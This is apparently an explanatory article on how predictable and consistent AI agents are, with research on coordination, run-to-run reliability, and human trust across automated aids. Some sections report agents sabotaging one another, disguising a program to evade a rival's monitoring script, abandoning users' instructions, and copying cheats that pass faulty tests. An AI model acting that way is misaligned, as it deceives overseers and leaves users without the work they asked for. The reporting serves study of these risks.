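It is zero when the prediction is exactly right. Otherwise, it is the average extra surprise the observer experiences because the prediction is wrong. For example, the supervisor who still expected agent A's old refund rate was surprised by 0.45 bits more per decision than someone who knew the new rate.

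An agent that plans $K$ steps ahead adds the penalty to the ordinary cost of its plan:

$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[ J_k + \gamma^k \lambda\, D_{KL}(q_k \,\|\, p_k) \right]$$

$J_k$ is the penalty for step $k$ in the task itself, such as for effort or delay. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much predictability matters. The discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later steps count less, because the forecasts will have changed by then.

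The agent plans in a repeating cycle:

1. It uses the model to forecast everyone's movements, including its own.
2. It produces many candidate plans by randomly varying its previous one.
3. It calculates the total cost $J$ of each candidate.
4. It averages the candidates, giving the cheapest ones the most weight, and starts moving.
5. It repeats the process with new observations.

This helps most when several solutions are equally good and the agents only need to choose the same one. Suppose two robots meet head-on and both use a model that gives a 60 per cent chance that each will keep left. A plan to keep left with certainty diverges from the model by 0.74 bits, and a plan to keep right with certainty diverges by 1.32 bits. If the routes are otherwise equally good, both robots keep left. Chiva Gil and colleagues call this a "soft social convention".

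In one simulation, robots at the corners of a square each had to swap places with the robot diagonally opposite. Averaged over 50 runs, the amount each robot revised its plan from one moment to the next fell from 2.12 without a penalty to 0.52 at $\lambda = 2.5$ and 0.50 at $\lambda = 5$.

Simulated cars got stuck in 30 per cent of runs at a T-junction and in 73 per cent of runs where two lanes merged, because both cars hesitated and each then predicted more hesitation from the other. With the penalty, the cars didn't get stuck in either place in any of the 30 runs, but they revised their plans more than before. The researchers attribute the extra revisions to forecasts that didn't quite follow the road. Another reason may be that a stationary car has little to revise.

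In another test, only one car planned this way, while the other vehicles followed recordings of real traffic from the self-driving company Waymo. The researchers ran four scenarios 30 times at each setting, and used much larger values of $\lambda$ because the other costs were on a different scale.

| Scenario | Collisions, $\lambda = 0$ | Collisions, $\lambda = 75$ | Collisions, $\lambda = 120$ | Distance in metres at $\lambda = 0$, 75, 120 |
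|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crossing | 43% | 0% | 0% | 75, 68, 56 |
| Second crossing | 87% | 0% | 23% | 76, 55, 38 |
| Intersection | 27% | 0% | 0% | 70, 73, 72 |
| Emergency | 53% | 0% | 0% | 61, 69, 60 |

A moderate penalty eliminated the collisions, but a larger one brought some back at the second crossing and halved the distance the car covered there. The researchers think the penalty helped by keeping the car in situations where it could forecast other vehicles well, since its prediction model had learned from human driving and made worse forecasts when the car drove unlike a human. These results can't show that human drivers would find the car easier to anticipate, because the recorded drivers couldn't react to it.

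A robot that tries to match an observer's mistaken expectation can fail at its task. In another simulation, the robot had to reach goal B, but the observer initially thought there was a 70 per cent chance that it was heading for goal A. With $\lambda$ at 20 or 40, the robot moved as the observer expected, which strengthened the mistaken belief, and it never reached B. A legible robot would have exaggerated its movement towards B to correct the belief.

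The convention also works only if the agents' models make similar forecasts. Chiva Gil and colleagues suggest that car manufacturers could agree on a shared model, but a person's expectations may differ from any model's forecasts. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a training method in which each agent learns to forecast its teammates' actions and to act in ways they can forecast, on the hypothesis that this will improve their coordination.

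### When an opaque partner earns more

Signals take time to send and are useful only once a person understands them. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) examines whether a robot should ever withhold information from a partner who wants the same outcome. It models the problem as a game in which a person and a robot act simultaneously for a fixed number of steps and share every reward. The robot has a fixed type, such as "capable" or "confused". The person knows how common each type is but not which one they are working with, and updates their belief about the robot's type as it acts.

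The best plan follows from the value $V$ of each situation, which combines the state of the task $s$ with the person's belief $b$:

$$V(s, b) = r(s) + \max_{a} \sum_i b(\theta_i)\, V\big(F(s, b, a_H, a_{R,i})\big)$$

$r(s)$ is the immediate reward, $b(\theta_i)$ is the probability the person assigns to type $i$, and $F$ gives the next state and belief. The plan $a$ contains a separate action $a_{R,i}$ for each type of robot but only one action $a_H$ for the person, who has to act without knowing the type. Different actions for each type may suit the robots better and reveal which type is present, but they make coordination harder until the person has learned the type. Sagheb and colleagues call a robot opaque if the person ends up with the same belief whatever its type.

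Their tower-building task shows why opacity can help. In each round, the person and the robot each add a block. They earn 0.5 points if the blocks match and lose 0.5 if they don't, and every tall block adds 0.1. A capable robot can lift any block, while a confused one can lift only small blocks. Suppose blocks differ only in size and the two types of robot are equally common. An opaque robot always picks a small block, so the person can do the same and the pair earns 0.5 points per round.

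A transparent robot picks a tall block if it is capable and a small one if it is confused. In the first round, the person has to guess, and the best guess earns 0.15 points on average. Once the person knows the type, the pair earns 0.7 points per round with a capable robot and 0.5 with a confused one, or 0.6 on average. The total depends on how many rounds they play and how quickly the person learns:

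| Rounds | Opaque robot | Transparent robot, person learns type after one round | Transparent robot, person learns type after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.55 | 5.10 |

Sagheb and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of other tasks. Opacity was the best policy from fewer starting points when the interaction lasted longer or the simulated person learned faster. In very short interactions, opacity was sometimes best even when the simulated person was an ideal learner.

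They then compared opaque and transparent robots in tests with people. Online, 30 participants each completed 12 short drives, sharing control of a simulated car with a virtual robot for three steps per drive. Participants scored higher with opaque partners overall and in two of the three individual driving tasks. In person, 13 participants each built eight six-block towers with a robot arm. They correctly identified the robot's type 75 per cent of the time when it was transparent and 48 per cent when it was opaque, which is no better than guessing. Even so, they scored higher with the opaque robot. Neither group clearly preferred one kind of partner.

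Sagheb and colleagues suggest that participants did better because an opaque robot picked the same block whatever its type, which made its choice easier to anticipate even though people couldn't tell which type they had.

However, the studies were small and covered only the conditions that favour opacity. Interactions lasted a few steps, and the robot's type varied between interactions, so what a participant learned about one partner might not apply to the next. Legible motion has helped in other tasks. Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that both predictable and legible motion improved performance when people and a robot worked together on a physical task.

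### Hiding differences in a group

Several agents can make themselves predictable in the same way as the opaque robot. If all three agents at the refund desk refuse any borderline request that arrives after day 30, the supervisor can predict every decision without knowing which agent made it. In the entropy calculation, knowing the agent's name would not reduce the uncertainty, because it is already zero.

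The agents still differ, though, and the differences may matter later. If the shop starts letting agents use their own judgement on expensive items, the supervisor, having seen hundreds of identical refusals, won't know which agents will refund generously and which will look for fraud. By using a common rule, the shop also gives up any better decisions the specialised agents could have made, just as a capable robot wastes its strength when it stacks only small blocks.

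People can even form false beliefs when different types of robot behave the same way. In one of Sagheb and colleagues' example games, a capable robot can help the person reach a near block or a more valuable distant one, and a confused robot can only move towards the near one. The person initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the robot is capable. Both types go for the near block, and after five steps the person is certain that the robot is confused, even when it isn't. That does no harm if the game ends there, but the person would underestimate the same robot in the next game.

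A person can sometimes uncover a hidden difference by doing something unusual. When the same game started nearer the distant block, both types of robot still went for the near one as long as the person acted optimally. If the person moved towards the distant block instead, a capable robot changed direction, which revealed its type. Made-up requests could also reveal a hidden difference at the refund desk, provided the common rule doesn't cover them.

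The right amount of openness may depend on who is dealing with the desk. A customer who contacts the shop once gains little from learning how the three agents differ and is helped more by a consistent answer. The supervisor works with the same agents for months, so knowing about each one is more useful, unless the shop keeps replacing or updating them.

Software agents can also avoid some of the trade-offs in these models. Sagheb and colleagues' robots could reveal their type only through their actions, so a robot sometimes had to choose a worse action to signal it. At the refund desk, a label on the supervisor's screen could identify the agent without changing the decision.

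A penalty for surprising the supervisor would be riskier. Suppose the supervisor expects a refund with 90 per cent probability, but the fraud agent has found strong evidence of cheating. Refusing with certainty has a divergence of 3.32 bits from that expectation, while refunding with certainty has a divergence of only 0.15 bits. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the agent would give the refund despite the evidence. The supervisor would have predicted the decision correctly and would be even less likely to expect a refusal next time.

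## How much agents differ in tests without people

The refund rates for agents A and B were made up to show the effects of a difference of a given size. To measure how much real agents differ, researchers run them without people and record what they do. Most of these tests keep the task the same and change one thing about the agents, such as their training, their instructions or what they have already seen.

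### Copies trained separately

Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. Partners that learn together can settle on any private convention that works, and another training run may produce a different one. To measure how much this matters, researchers use cross-play, in which they train several copies of an agent separately, usually from different random starting points, and then pair copies that have never played together. If the scores fall, the agents were relying on conventions that their new partners don't share.

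*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to explain the problem. Two players who can't communicate each pull a lever. If they pull the same lever, they score one point, except that one of the levers is worth only 0.9. Self-play agents learn to avoid that lever and settle on one of the other nine. Separately trained agents can't know which of the nine to pick, so they match one time in nine and score 0.11 points on average. They would score far more if both chose the 0.9 lever, which they could do without communicating because it is the only one that stands out.

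The researchers found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint about colour or rank, and the team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. Agents trained by a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

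The researchers proposed a method called Other-Play, which discourages such codes by shuffling the colour labels separately for each player in every practice game. A code that gives blue a special meaning then stops working. The researchers also tried an extra training task in which agents predicted whether each card was safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Hanabi score with own partner | Hanabi score in cross-play |
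|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The 12 agents for each method had four network designs, so some pairs differed in design as well as in starting point. Other-Play didn't remove every private code, and one agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". But Other-Play also helped in a small trial with human partners.

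The agents score almost identically with their training partners, so these scores don't show how differently the agents behave. A person who had learned to read one copy's hints would presumably misread another's too.

A year later, Hu, Lerer and colleagues nearly closed the gap in Hanabi in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). Their agents first learn to take hints literally, so a hint that a card is green means only that it is green. Further stages of training add conventions in a controlled way, so in theory every training run reaches the same result. After four stages, the agents scored 24.10 with their own partners and 23.76 in cross-play.

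They scored lower, 16.76, with a bot trained on records of human games. Other-Play agents averaged 21.77 in cross-play but scored only 8.55 with the same bot. Agents trained by the same method can work well together and still coordinate badly with a different kind of partner. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes cross-play as an easy-to-run proxy for play with completely different agents or with people.

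Cross-play may be a better guide to what happens when several companies build agents by the same published method. For *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues wrote 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in technical details, and kept the 11 that played the card game Yokai well enough. In cross-play, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions. The researchers tested only one game and one method.

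The newest results suggest that agents developed separately can be compatible without a special training method. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked language models to write programs that would play cooperative games well with independently written partners. Each model did this six times, in separate sessions with differently worded instructions, but it could test each draft only against copies of that draft.

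In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, ordinary self-play agents scored 172 with their own partners and 36 in cross-play. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196 in the same two tests, and programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 198 and 191. Programs by different models also worked together fairly well, and these two models' programs made the best pairs. Weaker models wrote less compatible programs.

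The result depended on what the researchers asked the models for. When they asked only for a high score with an identical partner, more capable models wrote more specialised programs, and the gap between self-play and cross-play scores widened.

Written conventions also helped. In Hanabi, Fable's programs averaged 14.87 with a bot that follows conventions used by human players, while off-belief agents averaged 5.19. When Fable had a description of those conventions, its programs averaged 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. At the refund desk, a policy that specified which date counts might likewise bring the cost agent's and the retention agent's decisions closer together. However, the language models in this study wrote programs that then chose the moves during the games, so the results are weak evidence of how consistently a language model acts when it makes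 each decision afresh.

### The same agent, run again

One agent may also act differently from one run to the next. A common measure of this is $\text{pass}^k$, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task $k$ times in a row. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent,

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time therefore has only a 43 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The similarly named pass@k is the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts, or $1 - (1-p)^k$. For an agent that succeeds half the time, pass@5 is 97 per cent and $\text{pass}^5$ is 3 per cent, so how good the agent looks depends on which measure its developer reports.

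The average $\text{pass}^k$ over many tasks helps to separate random failures from failures caused by task difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 per cent of all runs. If it has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, its average $\text{pass}^8$ is 43 per cent. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, the average is 90 per cent. A supervisor could learn not to give the agent the tasks it always fails, but couldn't avoid random failures this way.

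Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task. 165 of the tasks required web browsing and work with files, and another 26 simulated an airline's customer service, where agents can issue refunds and change bookings. Outcome consistency, the $(2p-1)^2$ measure, was low for all models, so agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Overall reliability improved only a little over that period, mostly in customer service.

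Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because a larger model can solve a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one. Agents also tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when".

Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. They attribute the remaining variation in those models to technical causes, such as rounding in arithmetic and the way a busy server groups requests. A shop that turns off this randomness may therefore still get different decisions from one run to the next.

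Rewording a request can have a similar effect. The researchers gave each agent five paraphrases of every task, and some models were much more sensitive to the wording than others. A supervisor may attribute the resulting differences to chance, even though the agent might answer each wording the same way every time.

Outcome consistency, too, has a limitation for a supervisor, because it records only success or failure. An agent that refunds the wrong amount in one run and wrongly refuses a refund in the next counts as consistent because it failed both times, even though nobody could have told the customer what to expect.

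Rabanser and colleagues' predictability score doesn't fill this gap, since it compares an agent's stated confidence with its success. They asked for that confidence only after the agent had finished, too late to help anyone anticipate its actions. The stated confidence could still help a supervisor decide which results to check, if the agent is less confident when it fails. An agent that reports 90 per cent confidence on every task and succeeds on 90 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help to find the failures. Recent models were generally better calibrated than older ones. They were also better at telling their successes from their failures in customer service, but not in the web and file tasks.

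These results cover two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each. The researchers note that turning off randomness may also have made the agents look more reliable than they would be at their most accurate settings.

### Incompatible instructions

Agents that are otherwise identical can differ in their objectives. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave three copies of one model incompatible tasks. Each copy had to rewrite the same Python program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents had four hours on a shared machine. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each of several Claude models.

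With every model, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down competing programs. Some agents disguised their work. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

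The models differed greatly in how the conflict ended. Mythos 5 agents agreed on a truce in 98 per cent of runs. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked the others out or the conflict never ended. In some other runs, all but one agent gave up. Agents that made a truce often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

Agents could still produce a surprising result after agreeing to a truce. Some Mythos 5 agents locked others out before making peace. In several runs, they held a contest to see which version performed best. In one of these, the losers abandoned their own instructions and accepted the Rust version, so a user who had asked for Go would have been left with Rust.

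Someone who knew all three instructions could have predicted a conflict, since no result could satisfy them all. They would also have needed to know the model to predict how the conflict would end, and even then a particular run could go differently. The disguises can also make failures harder to investigate, because a log that records the name a program reports may point to the wrong agent.

Copies of a model can behave very similarly without such differences in their instructions. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

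This similarity makes it easier to predict one agent from another, but it also means many agents may make the same mistake at once. In one run, agents sharing a limited job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic expects agents to vary more in real use, because they will have different backgrounds and therefore different contexts, and presumably won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation. Both expectations are plausible, but these experiments used only Claude models and could not test either one.

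### Facts that only one agent holds

In another Anthropic test, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also had facts of its own, and the group could identify the better option only by sharing them.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time, over 400 runs. Groups of the other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent of runs. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once it was in one place.

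A supervisor with the complete file would probably expect the group to reach the same conclusion as a well-informed agent. For most of these models, that prediction would be wrong more than half the time. A supervisor who instead knew which facts all the agents shared might predict the group's choice fairly well and could step in before the vote.

### What an agent has already seen

Past events can change an agent's behaviour even when its model and instructions stay the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this with programming problems that each included a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited code tailored to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the answer the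 test expected.

Most of the 17 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When it worked alone, it cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Agents cheated 4 per cent of the time when they saw only honest work in the record and 94 per cent of the time when they saw an accepted cheat.

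A supervisor couldn't predict this difference from the model's name. Suppose half the agents have seen an accepted cheat and half have seen only honest work. The supervisor's best guess about whether an agent will cheat is right 51 per cent of the time, rising to 95 per cent if the supervisor knows what that agent has seen. A forecast based on testing agents in isolation would be wrong about nearly every agent that had seen an accepted cheat.

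Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. When a note in the record showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A single sentence could also encourage agents to cheat when they had no example to copy. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and didn't read that sentence.

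The effect carried over to new tasks, at least within a conversation. Vaid gave agents a second problem and an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, at 39 against 32 per cent. Restarting an agent might therefore undo much of its teammates' influence, but a supervisor would have to know that the agent had been influenced.

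Models responded very differently. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This ranking may not be stable, as Vaid notes that another team found Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

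All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results show how strongly an earlier event can change an agent's behaviour, but not how often such events happen in ordinary work.

### When working together makes agents more alike

Agents with different roles may become more alike when they work together. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set up panels of three or four agents to review computer code, job applications or scientific papers. On a coding panel, for instance, one agent looked for security problems and another judged readability. The agents gave scores over five rounds and received the panel's views between rounds.

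In most settings, the variance of the scores within a panel fell by about half or more. Agents can still disagree after a drop of this size. For example, scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a variance of 1.25, and raising only the 2 to a 3 reduces it to 0.69. The average score also drifted towards one end of the scale, by up to half a point in some cases, and changed less with each round.

Panels that mixed models from different developers showed the same trends, which is a reason to doubt that mixing models will keep a group varied. This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's forecast, because the agents on each panel were discussing the same case, whereas deployed agents will often have different histories.

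Experience made identical agents behave differently in Vaid's tests, but an agent that copies a teammate's cheat also becomes more like that teammate, even as it becomes less like agents on teams where nobody cheated. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Ganesh and colleagues' hiring panels show how one member can sway a group. For two rounds, the researchers instructed one agent to favour candidates who fitted stereotypes. The other agents' scores became biased in the same direction, and the bias remained after the researchers removed the instruction. Two panels with identical members at the end could therefore give different verdicts if a member of only one panel had received such an instruction at the start.

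If the three agents at the refund desk discussed every borderline request, the supervisor would have less need to know which one wrote the reply and more need to know how the discussion began. The agents would differ less from each other, but outcomes could still vary from one request to the next if the first opinion tended to win.

The study covers only panels with a central exchange of views, and it measures agreement in numerical scores. Two agents that both give a 4 may have different reasons, and their scores could differ again on the next case.

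### What people would notice

None of these tests had people predict what an agent would do, so they measure how consistent agents are, not how consistent they seem to people. How consistent an agent seems depends on which part of its work a person sees. If an agent issues refunds by taking the same steps in a different order each time, a supervisor who watches it work may think it erratic, but a customer who sees only the refund has no reason to think so.

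A large change can also be invisible to a manager who reads only the "accepted" labels. Code that cheats passes the tests, so the team would appear to have started solving a difficult problem. If the manager learned about the cheat, they might lose trust in one agent or in the whole team, and Vaid's experiments can't show which.

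## Experiments on trust in groups of unequal agents

A manager who discovers that one agent has been cheating must decide how much to trust its teammates. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied whether people in such cases lose trust only in the part that failed (component-specific trust) or in the whole system (system-wide trust), mostly using automated aids such as fault detectors and drones.

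In the standard experiment, participants work with several aids at once. The researchers make one aid unreliable, keep the others perfect, and compare the results with those from a group or session in which every aid is perfect. Participants rate their trust in each aid, and the researchers record how often participants use it or follow its advice. Distrust has spread if people trust or use the perfect aids less when a faulty one is present.

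### One faulty gauge among several

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) asked 36 people to steer a simulated drone while watching two gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to merge their experience with both aids into a single estimate of the whole system's reliability. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes a journal article by Keller and Rice that used a similar flight task and aids that were 75, 85 or 100 per cent reliable. In that study, too, an unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one.

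People who judge two unequal aids by their average accuracy misjudge both. If one aid is right 75 per cent of the time and the other is always right, the average is 87.5 per cent, so people will trust the perfect aid too little and the faulty one too much. In larger groups with one faulty aid, excess trust in that aid becomes the bigger problem. If one aid is right 70 per cent of the time and seven are always right, the average is about 96 per cent, which is about 4 points too low for each perfect aid and 26 points too high for the faulty one.

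People probably judge each agent at least partly on its own record. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews the earlier experiments and describes a "pull-down" effect, in which trust falls most in the faulty aid and less in the others.

With two gauges, the faulty aid makes up half the system, so later experiments used more gauges. In 2010, Rice and Geels used four and dropped the flying task, so participants had nothing else to do. Rice and colleagues report that distrust still spread. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were 70 or 100 per cent reliable. Information about the aids and feedback on their performance helped participants do the task better. But judging by how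 often participants agreed with each aid, their trust was still largely system-wide.

*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports an experiment with eight gauges, each with its own aid. Seven aids were perfect, and one was 70 per cent reliable. The faulty aid either raised false alarms or missed real failures. Both kinds of error made participants less willing to act when a perfect aid raised an alarm, and less willing to leave a gauge alone when its perfect aid was silent. False alarms had a larger effect than misses. Rice and colleagues describe a 2013 journal article by Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark with the same design and conclusion.

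A fraud-detection agent at the refund desk raises a false alarm when it accuses an honest customer, and misses a fraud when it pays a cheat. The supervisor is more likely to hear about the false alarm, because an honest customer will complain about being accused but a cheat won't report being paid.

*Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026) found a similar result with drones. Participants monitored two drones while also managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, they trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less.

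According to Lopez and colleagues, people who trust system-wide, letting distrust of one aid spread to the others, respond more slowly, perform worse and spend more time checking aids that don't need it. System-wide trust would be useful, they add, in a processing plant that is safe only when every subsystem works, because an operator there should stop using all of them once one becomes unreliable.

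### When distrust should spread

One agent's failure can be real evidence about another. Suppose the supervisor of the refund desk thinks that each agent has a 20 per cent chance of being unreliable, and then learns that the fraud agent is. If the agents' faults are independent, the chance that the cost agent is unreliable is still 20 per cent. If both agents run on the same model and the fault lies in the model, the chance is 100 per cent. A supervisor who considers these two possibilities equally likely should put it at 60 per cent:

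$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$$

This suspicion should fade if the cost agent does well. Suppose an unreliable agent is right 70 per cent of the time and a reliable one always. After ten correct decisions in a row, the chance that the cost agent is unreliable is down to 4 per cent:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.7^{10}}{0.6 \times 0.7^{10} + 0.4} \approx 0.04$$

Sensible caution therefore can't easily explain why participants in the gauge experiments stayed distrustful, at least when they got feedback on aids that never failed. A supervisor who rarely learns whether a refund decision was right has more reason to stay suspicious than those participants had.

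Unlike gauges, agents can also corrupt one another. In Vaid's programming teams, nearly all agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat later cheated too, so a manager who distrusted the whole team after one such cheat would usually have been right.

When one device fails, people lose trust in other devices even if they know nothing about how those devices perform. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice asked 392 people, half from India and half from the United States, to imagine a flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped because of a fault in the automation, and the rest read about a flight with no fault. Everyone then rated their trust in ten devices and people on a scale from −3 to +3.

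Participants who read about the fault had less trust in the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens, and also in the crew, the maintenance manager and even the airline's chief executive. With the ratings of the masks left out, the fault accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in trust that the study's other factors didn't explain (partial eta squared = 0.179).

Rice and colleagues found similar results with 94 people who read about the oxygen masks and 120 who read about a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light. The effects were larger, at 0.37 and 0.33, but these figures include trust in the faulty device itself. Winter, Rice and colleagues also found system-wide trust when 782 people from India and the United States read similar scenarios (*Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation*).

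Some of this loss may be reasonable, because an airline that neglects its oxygen masks may also neglect its landing gear, and participants had no record of how the landing gear had performed. Emotion also seems to play a part. In Rice and colleagues' studies, people who reported negative feelings about automation failures lost more trust in the devices that still worked. These feelings accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in how much trust people lost in the flight study and 18 per cent in the car study. Age, gender, income and knowledge of automation did not help to predict the loss.

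Mehta and Rice found that, among Indian participants, accounting for feelings about the flight cut the link between the fault and trust in the other devices by about half. But participants reported their feelings and their trust in the same questionnaire, so distrust may have caused some of the bad feeling.

### People who kept their judgments separate

The earliest experiments gave the opposite result. Lopez and colleagues recount that in 1992 and 1994, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave to the automation. When one subsystem sometimes failed, participants' trust in it changed without a matching change in trust in the other two.

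Experienced fighter pilots also appear to judge each drone separately. In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, an experiment by Joseph Lyons and colleagues, 13 pilots each flew six missions with four drones in a cockpit simulator (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*). In four of the missions, one drone made an error by falling behind the formation before correcting itself (Mator and Piper, *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*). If a pilot didn't report the error within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot picked one drone to attack a ground target and then rated the drones.

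The unreliable drone required more mental effort from the pilots, but it didn't significantly reduce their trust in the others. Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a modest drop in trust, and the error was fairly mild because it corrected itself. The choice of a drone for the attack doesn't settle the question either, because a pilot who had lost some trust in all four drones would still choose one of the three that hadn't made an error. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to replicate the result in other settings.

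People who supervised three automated tasks that differed in appearance and purpose also trusted each task separately. Their trust fell only for the task that had become unreliable, although coding problems with one of the tasks compromised the findings.

Expertise could explain the pilots' results, since most of the experiments in which distrust spread used students. But Lopez and colleagues note that participants in some of those experiments were military cadets, who may have had some familiarity with the systems. Time spent with the particular system may matter more than general expertise. Most participants in this field's studies use a system for less than an hour. Lopez and colleagues know of only three studies that ran over several days, two of them by Lee and Moray, and all three are among the few that found component-specific trust. Nobody had tested the effect of exposure directly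 when Lopez and colleagues wrote.

Feedback seems to help only partly. In a drone experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, which Lopez and colleagues summarise, participants received feedback on each drone's performance. They no longer gave every drone the same level of trust, but the unreliable one still lowered their trust in the rest. This agrees with the four-gauge results.

Task similarity could plausibly explain some of the differences. Gauge aids all do the same job, so it's natural to think of them as one system, while the pasteurisation plant and the three different tasks gave people more reason to form separate judgments. Yet distrust spread between oxygen masks and landing gear, which have little in common. Different tasks may keep judgments separate only when people have seen how each device performs.

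Lopez and colleagues suggest workload as another explanation for system-wide trust. Experiments that found such trust often imposed time limits or a demanding second task, which may have left people too busy to keep track of each aid. Workload can't be the whole explanation, because distrust also spread in the four-gauge experiment without a second task. No experiment described here compares the effects of expertise, exposure, task similarity and workload, so their relative importance is unknown.

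### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tested whether people keep their trust in each component separate when each has its own identity. They had 82 students use a phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house. In each room, the students could move a slider themselves or let a voice assistant set the lights. Half of the students had one assistant for all four rooms, while the rest had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice.

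The assistants made no mistakes in the first 12 trials. In the next 48, the living-room automation failed 40 per cent of the time, while the automation in the other rooms never failed. After each task a student had delegated, the assistant announced whether it had set that room's lights correctly, so students with a single assistant could also tell which room's automation had failed. Students rated their trust in the automation of each room from 0 to 100 after the first 12 trials and again at the end.

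| Measure | One voice, all rooms reliable | One voice, living room unreliable | Four voices, all rooms reliable | Four voices, living room unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in living-room automation | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in other rooms' automation, average | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Trials in which students delegated the living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Trials in which they delegated another room, average | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

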